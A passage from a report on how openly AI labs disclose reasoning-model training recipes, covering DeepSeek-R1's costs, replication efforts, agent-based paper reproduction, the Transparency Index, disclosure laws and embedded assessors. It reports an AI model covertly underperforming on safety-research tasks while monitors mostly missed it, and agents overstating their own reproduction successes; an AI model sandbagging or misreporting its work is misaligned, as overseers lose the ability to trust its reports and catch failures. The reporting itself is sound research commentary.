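Scientific American puts the cost of the base model at about six million dollars, which makes the listed work a little under 5% of the combined total. The article's subheading says DeepSeek made R1 for 300,000 dollars, and many readers will remember only that number. A lab starting from nothing would also have to pay for the base model, so the smaller figure is right only for a lab that already has one.

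The smaller figure is also incomplete as a research budget. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100 processors, but the cost table counts only hours on the newer H800. The table has no line for those experiments, the unsuccessful runs with smaller models, the attempts at process rewards and tree search, or the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained for more than 10,000 steps to compare with distillation.

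### What R1's critics still want

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by an AI governance researcher who published a commentary on the R1 paper, mainly criticises how the paper reports its data. The essay acknowledges that the 83 pages of supplementary material count the mathematics and coding problems in detail, but says they don't explain where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it has biases or copyright problems. It also criticises the safety tests for using fixed prompts, when real attackers adapt, and the paper for not discussing who is responsible for harmful output.

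The essay's criticism of the data goes slightly too far. *DeepSeek-R1* names Codeforces and AtCoder as the sources of the contest problems for R1's cold start, and it says the science and logic questions in the SFT data came from public textbooks and online collections. It also breaks down the 804,745 SFT examples by subject, with 395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in code. But these descriptions are too general for anyone to assemble the same set, and DeepSeek released only samples of the data, so the essay is right that outsiders can't check the full set for errors, bias or copied test questions.

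The missing data also made it harder to settle an accusation. According to media reports, OpenAI researchers thought in early 2025 that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1. DeepSeek told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from those models, though the base model's training data included web pages that contained some of their output. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that this answer was as convincing as any publication could be. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, couldn't be completely sure but noted that other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested that the recipe didn't need OpenAI's data. Confirming whether DeepSeek used any would still require the training data.

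Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, praised DeepSeek for revealing enough for others to verify and improve its algorithms. But in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Kambhampati cautioned against treating R1's written reasoning as a record of how it solves problems, since an outcome reward also reinforces the dead ends. Kambhampati also argued that a fixed benchmark can't show whether a model reasoned out an answer or remembered it. Publishing more about the training would help with the second objection, because outsiders could search the data for the test questions, but even full disclosure wouldn't resolve the first.

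### What Olmo 3's full release allows

Olmo 3 includes what R1's critics asked for: its pretraining data, SFT examples, reinforcement learning problems, training code and intermediate checkpoints can all be downloaded. Outsiders can search the data for a test question instead of relying on the developer's filter. They can also start from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, change one part of the training, and measure the effect.

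Researchers have already used this openness. The study described earlier of where models lose their variety followed Olmo 3 Think through its SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages. Another team used checkpoints of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, to test how pretraining affects a model's response to random rewards. OpenAI also used Olmo 3 in a published experiment on whether reinforcement learning changes a model's control over its own reasoning text. Outsiders couldn't do the first two studies on o1 or Astra, and R1's release doesn't include the intermediate checkpoints those studies require.

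Even with complete documentation, outsiders can't fully explain a model that was trained on the output of less open models. Olmo 3 Think learned from the reasoning traces of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, neither of which has public training data. Outsiders can inspect every trace but can't find out why those models produced it. If R1 picked up an odd habit from its reward model, Olmo 3 Think may have learned it too.

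The release is also from 2025, and the Olmo models are much smaller than the leading closed ones. An experiment on Olmo can show that a training method has an effect, but not how large the effect would be in a model like Astra. The release is most useful for studying causes, because researchers can change one stage and keep the rest the same.

### When a lab reports the effects but not the method

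OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* is an unusually frank account of a problem in its own model. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The gap grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour.

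This is important information, and a lab worried only about its image could have kept it private. But outsiders can't investigate the cause without checkpoints from before and after the gap grew, and descriptions of the rewards and tasks used in between. With those, they could repeat that part of the training several times, removing a different reward each time, to see which version closed the gap. OpenAI hasn't found the cause even with full access, so the recipe alone might not be enough, but outside researchers could still try ideas that OpenAI's team had missed.

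The report also shows how quickly a system card can become outdated. In September, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on a broad set of tests. Two months later, it reported a failure in Astra that Sol had barely shown. A model can improve on average and still get worse in one area, but the card gave readers no reason to expect this failure.

Anthropic's December 2026 post has the same weakness on a different subject. It gives a ceiling of $10^{26}$ operations for most of the year's Claude models and adds that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. That correction is useful because people use such estimates to forecast progress. But a ceiling on the total doesn't show how much went to reinforcement learning. If a model used the full $10^{26}$ operations, all on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning would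 take roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ at R1-Zero's ratio of about 4% between the two, and about $17 \times 10^{24}$ at M4's 20%. With such a wide range, an outsider can't tell whether a better Claude model came from more reinforcement learning or from a better recipe.

Closed labs also publish results on grading the reasoning text, including their own mistakes. These reports are useful evidence about risks, and outside researchers can often test the same effect in a small open model. But they are a poor guide to how the labs trained their main models.

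### Where open-weight reports are thin too

Downloadable weights let anyone test the finished model, but they don't contain the problems it trained on. For R1, DeepSeek published the size of each problem set and some sample prompts, but not the full sets. Another lab can collect 26,000 mathematics problems, but if its model does worse, it won't know whether the problems or the training caused the difference. Outsiders can't recover the original problems by questioning R1 either, because a model usually can't list its training examples reliably.

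Data for reward models is even harder to replace. Guo and colleagues report that the prompts for R1's helpfulness reward model came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. An outsider could have DeepSeek-V3 judge new pairs of responses, as DeepSeek did, but the resulting reward model would have different flaws for the policy to exploit. Those users may not have agreed to publication, which would be a good reason to withhold their prompts. DeepSeek could still release the pairs whose prompts came from public datasets, or the reward model itself.

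Newer systems have more parts to describe. MiniMax's post on Forge helps engineers who want to build similar training software, but an agent also learns from its environments, tools and graders, so a complete account would have to include those. For DeepSeek-V4, it would have to include the data and reward for each of the more than ten specialists that are merged into the final model.

Developers disclose least about the cost of failed and exploratory runs. The ScaleRL study is a rare exception, and its largest run used at most a quarter of the project's GPU-hours. The project set out to compare recipes, so it probably had a larger share of exploratory runs than an ordinary model release. If R1's share were also a quarter, DeepSeek's total would rise from 147,000 GPU-hours to about 590,000, and the cost from 294,000 dollars to nearly 1.2 million. Nobody outside the company knows the real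 share, so for a lab planning a similar project, 294,000 dollars is better read as the cost of repeating a recipe that already works.

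## Rebuilding a published result

Outsiders can reproduce a training result by rerunning the developer's code on the developer's data, or by rebuilding the method from a written description. A rerun is easier, but it repeats any bug in the original. A successful rebuild is stronger evidence, because the result then doesn't depend on one team's software. A failed rebuild is hard to interpret, since the fault may lie in the description, in the new team's work or in chance. Outsiders had to rebuild R1 because DeepSeek released the weights without the training data or code.

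### What has to match

The first thing to match is the base model. The public results table for verl, the open-source training program behind DAPO, gives an AIME 2024 score of 36.3% for DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, got 17.9% with the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The recipes differed too, but in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the math model scored about 21% and the general model about 3% before any reinforcement learning.

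The next step is to choose the training problems. Hu and colleagues found that training on the 7,500 problems in MATH's training set soon stopped helping, while a more varied set of 57,000 gave better results.

The verifier affects the training data as well as the reward. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, describes how Bespoke Labs filtered R1's reasoning traces for SFT. Only 25% of the traces passed when the lab used fixed rules to discard wrong answers, but 73% passed once it used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Two teams could therefore start with the same questions and teacher but end up with very different training sets.

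DAPO's developers made checking easier by having a language model rewrite problems so that every answer is a whole number. One example in *DAPO* asks for the smallest $x$ on the circle

$$x^2 + y^2 - 22x - 16y + 113 = 0.$$

The paper gives the answer as $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, but the circle's radius is $\sqrt{72}$, so the smallest $x$ is $11 - 6\sqrt{2}$. The rewritten problem asks for the sum of the three integers in the answer, which is 19 for both expressions (11 + 2 + 6 and 11 + 6 + 2). The reference answer of 19 is therefore correct only by luck, and a model that made the same mistake as the paper would earn the full reward.

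Training code and settings are hard to separate because any setting a paper omits takes the default value in the new team's software. Hu and colleagues found that PPO trained steadily with $\lambda$ set to 1 and became unstable at 0.95, which agrees with DeepSeek's test.

Finally, a team with too few processors has to use a smaller model, fewer rollouts or shorter responses, which makes its experiment different from the published one.

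### How far Open-R1 got

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, started the best-known attempt to replicate R1 in January 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company planned to finish within a few weeks, using a cluster of 768 H100 processors. Hugging Face's *Open R1* page divides the work into three steps: replicating the small distilled models, then the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and then the full multi-stage pipeline.

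The company completed the first step on 26 May 2025. It released 350,000 verified reasoning traces from R1 and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model from the same base as DeepSeek's. A year later, the project's page still did not list the other two steps as complete.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's distilled 7B model | 52.7 | 89.0 | 52.8 | 39.4 |
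| DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, tested by Hugging Face | 51.3 | 93.5 | 52.4 | 37.4 |

The new model matches DeepSeek's on three of the four tests and falls short on MATH-500. Other teams matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues list 72.7% for a model trained on AM, a set of 1.4 million examples, and 73.0% for Light-R1, which started from an instruction-tuned model instead of a pretrained one. Several groups have therefore confirmed that R1's traces can turn an ordinary model into a good reasoner, but their results don't show how to make R1, because all of them needed R1 to write the traces.

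The survey also found that only the developers of two replication datasets, Light-R1 and LIMO, reported properly checking them for leaked test questions. Light-R1's developers found parts of MATH-500 in several of the other datasets, including one from Open-R1.

Hugging Face also retested the six distilled models that DeepSeek had released. Most scores were close to DeepSeek's, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, against a reported 70.0%. Hugging Face suggests that different numbers of responses per question explain such gaps. But if DeepSeek averaged over 64 attempts, as Hugging Face did, sampling noise in the difference would be at most about 1.6 points, too little to explain the whole 7-point gap. A difference in prompts, software or grading seems more likely.

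### From 30 points to 50

The DAPO team tried something closer to Open-R1's second step. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning and reported 47% on AIME 2024. The DAPO team got only 30% with plain GRPO on the same base model. They noted that other groups had run into similar trouble, and they suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details.

They then added their changes one at a time. The last column shows the scores that verl's *Recipe* (2025) gives for three later runs of the released code.

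| Configuration | Score in the paper | Gain | Later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | | |
| Truncated responses left out of the update | 36 | +6 | |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 | |
| Penalty near the maximum length | 41 | +3 | 44 |
| Averaging over all tokens | 42 | +1 | 50 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 | 52 |

The later runs reproduced the final score, but the contributions of the individual techniques changed. Dynamic sampling added only two points, while token averaging added six. The 44-point run used different processors and older software, which may account for part of the six-point gain. A lab that wants DAPO's result should adopt the whole recipe and put little weight on the measured contribution of any single part.

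The later runs also weren't independent, because the two people who ran them had worked on DAPO itself. The runs do show that the public code works, which outsiders can't check for R1.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what explains the original 17-point gap. One possible cause is that DAPO used a different set of problems, 17,000 of its own. Another is DeepSeek's unusually wide clipping margin, but DeepSeek reported that margin for R1's first stage, not for the Qwen experiment.

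### Open-Reasoner-Zero

Hu and colleagues, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached DeepSeek's score with a different method. They used ordinary PPO with a value model and no reference penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with no format reward. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 129,000 problems, then for another 100 steps on about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts. They released the code, settings, data and weights.

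| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.1 | 92.2 | 55.5 |

The results that Hu and colleagues call superior lead by about one point or less, which is better described as a tie. A tie is still a good result for a rebuild, because it shows that neither GRPO nor any of DAPO's changes is essential for reaching this level.

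The efficiency claims are weaker. Hu and colleagues say they needed a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 rollouts (64 for each of 128 problems), so their 1,200 steps used about 9.8 million rollouts. If DeepSeek used the same batch size as for R1-Zero, 512 rollouts per step, its 10,000 steps used about 5.1 million rollouts. Open-Reasoner-Zero would then have needed nearly twice as many.

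*DAPO* reports needing half of DeepSeek's steps, but this comparison also calls for caution because a step can require extra generation. With the example settings in verl's recipe, the program generates rollouts for at least 1,536 problems to fill each batch of 512. Half the steps could therefore require more generation than DeepSeek's whole run.

### When the environment must be rebuilt too

For a mathematics problem, the environment is just a question and an answer. An agent that works in a command line needs a separate container for every task, with the right files and programs in it, and tests that inspect the result. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a 2026 log, records what happened when one group tried six open recipes of this kind:

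| Recipe | Task | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | Command-line jobs | Qwen2.5-7B | Success rate rose from about 15.5% to 51% |
| Echo | Command-line jobs | Qwen3-8B | Plain GRPO rose from 25.4% to 30.8%; Echo's own method crashed at step 23 |
| slime's coding agent | Coding | Qwen3.6-35B | Never ran |
| Polar | Fixing real software bugs | Qwen3.5-4B | Reward went up and down; abandoned |
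| tau-bench | Retail customer service | Qwen3-4B | Rose from 73.9% to 79.1%, then paused because it was too slow |
| Search-R1 | Answering questions with a search tool | Qwen2.5-3B | Steady improvement |

Endless Terminals worked best, although the group had only 2,162 training tasks instead of the original paper's 3,255. About 5.5% of the tasks they downloaded wouldn't build, some because of missing programs or a blocked network connection. The test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and the group didn't run Terminal-Bench, the harder outside benchmark, so they confirmed that the model learns the task but not that the skill carries over to other tasks.

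Echo adds a second training objective to GRPO, predicting what the terminal will print. In the log, Echo scored 27.9% and plain GRPO 24.2% at the only point where both had scores. But the test had 60 tasks with four attempts each, so a lead of that size could easily be luck. A full reproduction is impossible because 6,170 of the paper's 8,770 tasks are unpublished.

Slime's example described the data format but included no training tasks, and it depended on a paid remote sandbox service that the group didn't have. Polar ran, but the group's setup barely resembled the original. They used a 4-billion-parameter model instead of a 32-billion one, 293 tasks instead of 4,500, and a tenth of the learning rate, lowered because the gradients kept breaking down. Stuck agents also failed to time out, and memory ran out after about 60 steps. The failure is therefore very weak evidence about whether Polar's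 method works.

In tau-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and the group reached it through an outside service. The processors that generated the agent's replies sat almost idle while they waited for the customer's, so each step took about 20 minutes. Search-R1 needed only a search program running on the same machine, which is probably why rebuilding it went so smoothly.

### Details that go missing

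There are too few of these attempts to rank the causes of failure, but several faults recur, and many of them produce no error message.

A common fault is mishandling where a response begins or ends. In Search-R1, the generation program didn't stop when the model finished a search request, and training included the extra text. The run didn't crash, so the group could have mistaken the damage for a limit of the method. Hugging Face warns that the conversation template for DeepSeek's distilled models inserts the opening reasoning tag itself, which can interfere with a reward that checks whether the model wrote the tag. It also warns that Qwen's base models need a particular end marker, and that a model trained with the wrong one may not learn when to stop.

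A paper can also describe a component that its best run didn't use, and someone working only from the paper would include it. The first change in *DAPO*'s step-by-step comparison leaves truncated responses out of the update, and it appears to add six points. According to verl's notes, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without this change because the length penalty does a similar job.

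Software versions matter too. The verl team lists the exact software image for each run and warns that a common speed setting may make the model worse, though they hadn't found out why. They advise changing one thing at a time. For agents, the tasks themselves are more often missing, and careful settings can't make up for that.

Before starting the main training run, a team can check its setup by reproducing an intermediate number from the paper, which takes little compute. If the paper reports a baseline of 15.6% and the team measures 8%, its prompt, checker or model differs from the paper's, and the cause will be harder to find after training.

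### What a reproduction costs

The Endless Terminals run took 550 steps of eight or nine minutes on four GPUs, or about 310 GPU-hours. The *DAPO* project page lists 128 GPUs but doesn't give the length of the run, so the table's figure is based on an assumed run of one week. The R1 figures come from *DeepSeek-R1*. The costs are again calculated at two dollars per GPU-hour.

| Run | Model size | GPU-hours | Cost |
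|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 7 billion | 310 | $620 |
| DAPO, assuming one week | 32 billion | 21,500 | $43,000 |
| R1-Zero | 660 billion | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1-Zero and R1, with SFT data | 660 billion | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The table shows the cost of one successful run. A team that needs four tries will pay about four times as much. The table also leaves out staff time, which in the small projects probably costs more than the processors.

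The 147,000 GPU-hours would take about eight days on Hugging Face's 768 H100s, if each did the same work per hour as one of DeepSeek's H800s. The company presumably needed the cluster for other work too, but the final runs were still within its reach, so the missing data and the trial and error look like bigger obstacles than raw compute. That is no longer true of the largest systems, since a run like Beam's, at roughly seven million GPU-hours, would cost about 14 million dollars at the same rate.

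### Why a small success doesn't confirm a large one

Hu and colleagues used the same training method on four sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.0 | 31.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.5 | 58.0 |
| 7 billion | 17.9 | 81.4 |
| 32 billion | 48.1 | 92.2 |

A team that could afford only the 1.5-billion-parameter version would get a model that solves about one AIME problem in 30, and might decide that the method hardly works. A team could just as easily make the opposite mistake, because a method that works at 7 billion parameters can fail in a run ten times as long or in a large mixture-of-experts model, where the choice of experts shifts between updates.

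Small successes can also have a cause other than the one being tested, as the experiments with random rewards on Qwen2.5 showed. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero both used Qwen2.5-32B, so they are a fair test of DeepSeek's claim about that model, and they support it well. They are only indirect evidence for the claim that reinforcement learning alone took DeepSeek's own base model from 15.6% to 77.9%.

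Anyone with enough hardware can download R1 and check its final scores, but nobody in these projects has checked at full size whether the published steps lead to those scores.

### Using AI agents to reproduce papers

Researchers have been testing whether AI agents can reproduce published results since at least 2024. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2025. Each agent had one attempt per paper to reproduce a single chosen result. A language model then graded the logs and outputs, accepting the agent's own verdict only if the evidence supported it.

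| What the paper's authors had released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | 15% |

Agents did worst when they had to rebuild the method. Their most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers, which happened in 63 of 400 attempts. Failed attempts used on average 29% of their compute allowance, so lack of compute was rarely the problem. On the 12 papers with the largest allowance, 96 GPU-hours each, the agents succeeded once in 48 attempts and used 6.2% of the time available.

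The agents' assessments of their own work were also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successful runs, but the grader passed only 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and the grader passed 27.

The experiment was cheap, at about 12 dollars per run and 66 dollars per confirmed result. But Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so stronger agents may well do better. They also covered machine learning in general and capped each paper at 96 GPU-hours, which DAPO's 128 GPUs would use up in 45 minutes. They had no human attempts for comparison, and in the 76 runs where the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the reported number, they can't tell whether the agent, the hardware, chance or the paper was at fault.

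Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a larger and looser effort that summer, a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers. Automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and a false or contested claim in 23%. It rated 266 papers as fully reproduced.

Most of those tests must have been small. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* page offered 20 dollars of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied, enough for about ten GPU-hours at the rate used above. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so one failed attempt by an agent is reason to look more closely at a paper but not enough to reject it.

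## How disclosure is scored, required and resisted

Outsiders can rebuild only what a lab has published, and labs mostly decide what to publish. Researchers score labs' openness in an annual index, and recent laws require some disclosure, but neither makes much of a reinforcement learning recipe public. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few outside assessors see more than the public does.

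### How the Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, compute and training methods, while 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use after release.

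Seven companies wrote their own reports on their main model. Wan and colleagues compiled the other six reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent that found some information they had missed. Two people independently scored each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled, partly because a company can disclose new information in its report. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI didn't write reports, which puts them at some disadvantage.

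### Why the fall from 58 overstates the change

The average in 2024 was 58, but only nine indicators have stayed the same since then. Another 36 were altered and 55 are new. Some are also stricter. A company could once earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for after pretraining.

The set of companies scored also changed. According to the home page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney were new. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points, so most of the 17-point drop in the overall average comes from the change in companies.

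Some of the decline is real, though. OpenAI named its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta stopped describing its training stages and objectives and published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's upstream score fell from 15 points to zero. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%.

The December 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper by Wan and colleagues in 2026, but its scores are for models from the first half of 2025.

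### What six reasoning models scored on training

These are the points that six models earned on the subjects closest to a training recipe:

| Model | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) | Model information (of 4) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Claude 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 32 |
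| Qwen 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The total score is a poor guide to how much a company has disclosed about training. Claude 4 scored 14 points more than R1 overall, but earned only 3 of the 34 upstream points, while R1 earned 11. Anthropic did much better on safety tests and usage policies, which don't show how it trained the model.

Two indicators bear directly on post-training. A company earns one point for listing every training stage and another for explaining what each stage is for. R1 earned both points, while o3 and Claude 4 earned neither. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI cited a statement about using ten times as much training compute in reinforcement learning, but the scorers found nothing substantive in it about the stages. In CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic mentions human feedback, training on written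 principles and training of character traits, but the scorers couldn't tell what the stages were.

The scoring can be oddly strict. DeepSeek published its GPU-hours, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* acknowledges that a reader could use them to estimate total compute. But DeepSeek got no point on the indicator for total compute, because it requires the number of operations.

Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee a usable recipe, because no indicator specifically requires the reward formula, the verifier's known errors or the clipping limits. The scorers' example of a good answer about objectives has only one sentence on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The indicator for training code is more demanding, and only IBM met it.

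IBM also published a rough budget of $10 million for its 8-billion-parameter Granite model, with $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for searching for good settings, the final pretraining run, and post-training, including its experiments. DeepSeek's cost table lacks this kind of information about exploratory work. IBM shows that a commercial company can publish nearly everything, although its small model probably contains fewer secrets that rivals would want than a leading model does.

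Publishing a model's weights doesn't make up for missing training details. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

### What the law requires

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets | What only regulators or customers get |
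|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In effect since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Regulators can request details of training methods and compute. Companies building on the model get information on its abilities and limits. |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The state gets reports of serious safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use. |
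| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework | The state gets reports of serious safety incidents. |

The EU law comes closest to covering a recipe. Its Annex XI requires developers to document details including their training techniques, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise. For a reasoning model, that should include at least an outline of the reward. But developers submit this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

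The public summary covers the kinds of data used and their main sources. It could show that a developer trained on another model's output, as Olmo 3's developer did, but it wouldn't give the reward, the algorithm or a set of problems that another lab could train on. Wan and colleagues expected this duty to make companies more open about data, and they designed some of their indicators to match the official template. The Index has no 2026 edition, so it can't show whether that happened.

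Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. The earlier estimate for DeepSeek-V4's pretraining was about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below that threshold, so reinforcement learning could add enough compute to bring such a model under the documentation duties.

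SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and, for each new frontier model, its intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. It doesn't require them to disclose any part of a training recipe, and they can remove trade secrets from what they publish. xAI (2025) describes its risk framework as an outline of its policies for handling significant risks and says that it complies with the law. Judging by xAI's upstream scores, a company can meet this kind of requirement and still disclose almost nothing about how it trains its models.

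The California law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models used fewer, so the law apparently didn't require reports on them, but Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. A threshold based on compute covers fewer models as training becomes more efficient.

New York amended its law to resemble California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither law will make training recipes public.

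### Why labs withhold their recipes

Anthropic told Wan and colleagues that it was withholding proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It also argued that naming the sources of licensed data wouldn't necessarily make its development more responsible.

Google argued more specifically that compute figures, combined with the number of parameters, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if it also had to describe the architecture and training data. It added that the same combination could help bad actors reverse-engineer its models, and that describing its data could help someone poison the models by planting harmful material where the company will collect it.

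Several teams built on R1's method within months of its publication, so the worry about imitation is well founded. A company that spends heavily on finding a good recipe has a reason to keep it private.

The misuse argument is stronger for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Few people have the enormous cluster needed to use pretraining details, but anyone can start reinforcement learning from an open-weight model, and some useful runs cost only hundreds of dollars. The danger also depends on the task. A recipe for training on competition mathematics is much less worrying than a set of problems and rewards for finding software vulnerabilities, and a lab could publish the first without the second.

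Companies also have reasons for withholding information that they are less likely to put in a report. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, all ranked in the middle of the Index. Wan and colleagues guess that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher, perhaps because their customers take on some of the risk and ask more questions.

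Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends more on how much each company cares about it than on industry-wide pressures. That may underestimate the pressure on the leading labs, but it fits the spread of scores. Writer earned full marks for compute without releasing its model's weights, which suggests that competition doesn't make openness impossible.

### The case for publishing more

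Wan and colleagues stress the importance of outside checks. No company in the Index reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and only IBM and AI21 Labs released enough code and prompts for others to repeat their capability tests. A developer could report the overlap without revealing the training set, so competition is a weak reason to withhold it.

Others want disclosure for safety reasons. As described earlier, Redwood Research wants labs to report how far their models can reason without writing anything down. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar request when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models. A model can fail a dangerous task because it can't do it or because it refuses to try, so METR asked for results that separated the two. OpenAI's paper included results for a version trained only to stop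 refusing, and described how that version was trained. OpenAI published this method despite an obvious risk of misuse, because readers needed it to interpret the test.

Mozilla supports disclosure for the sake of shared progress and control. In its introduction to the 2026 report, it praises a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released the weights, data and training code. People who have all three can adapt a model to needs that no company finds profitable to serve, without a supplier's permission. A published reinforcement learning recipe would help in the same way, since a small group could apply it to its own language or field.

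A lab could also start by publishing one number, the compute used to train each model. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks companies to do this. The article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising to be "extremely transparent" and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing that the public deserves to know what is going on. Labs already know the figure, so they could release it immediately.

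Google's objection applies mainly to combinations of facts, and a rival could learn little from a single compute total. Anthropic, which disclosed nothing about Claude 4's compute, has already gone partway by giving an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. A separate figure for reinforcement learning would be more useful for judging a recipe, but it would also reveal more to competitors.

### Assessors inside the labs

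A lab can also show outsiders its work in confidence. The terms used to be restrictive. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed AI companies, OpenAI said evaluators could publish freely about models it had already released but needed its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared in its system cards.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes a much closer arrangement. Six METR staff members have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

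OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

It is unclear how far these arrangements cover training methods. With access like an employee's, METR's staff could learn a good deal about Anthropic's rewards and training data, but they may not have been asked to review them. At OpenAI, coverage depends on each assessor's scope. Both companies would probably treat a full reward formula or set of training problems as confidential, so the recipe is unlikely to appear in a public report.

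Assessors could still check particular claims about training without publishing the details. With the right records, they could confirm whether a grader saw the chain of thought, or whether test questions had leaked into the training problems. Another lab couldn't rebuild the model from these findings, but readers would have more reason to believe what the company said about it.

They would also have to trust the assessors, whom the company has chosen and whose evidence nobody else can see. The comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates the assessors' authority, because examiners have legal powers to inspect a bank, while METR's staff can see only what Anthropic has agreed to show them.
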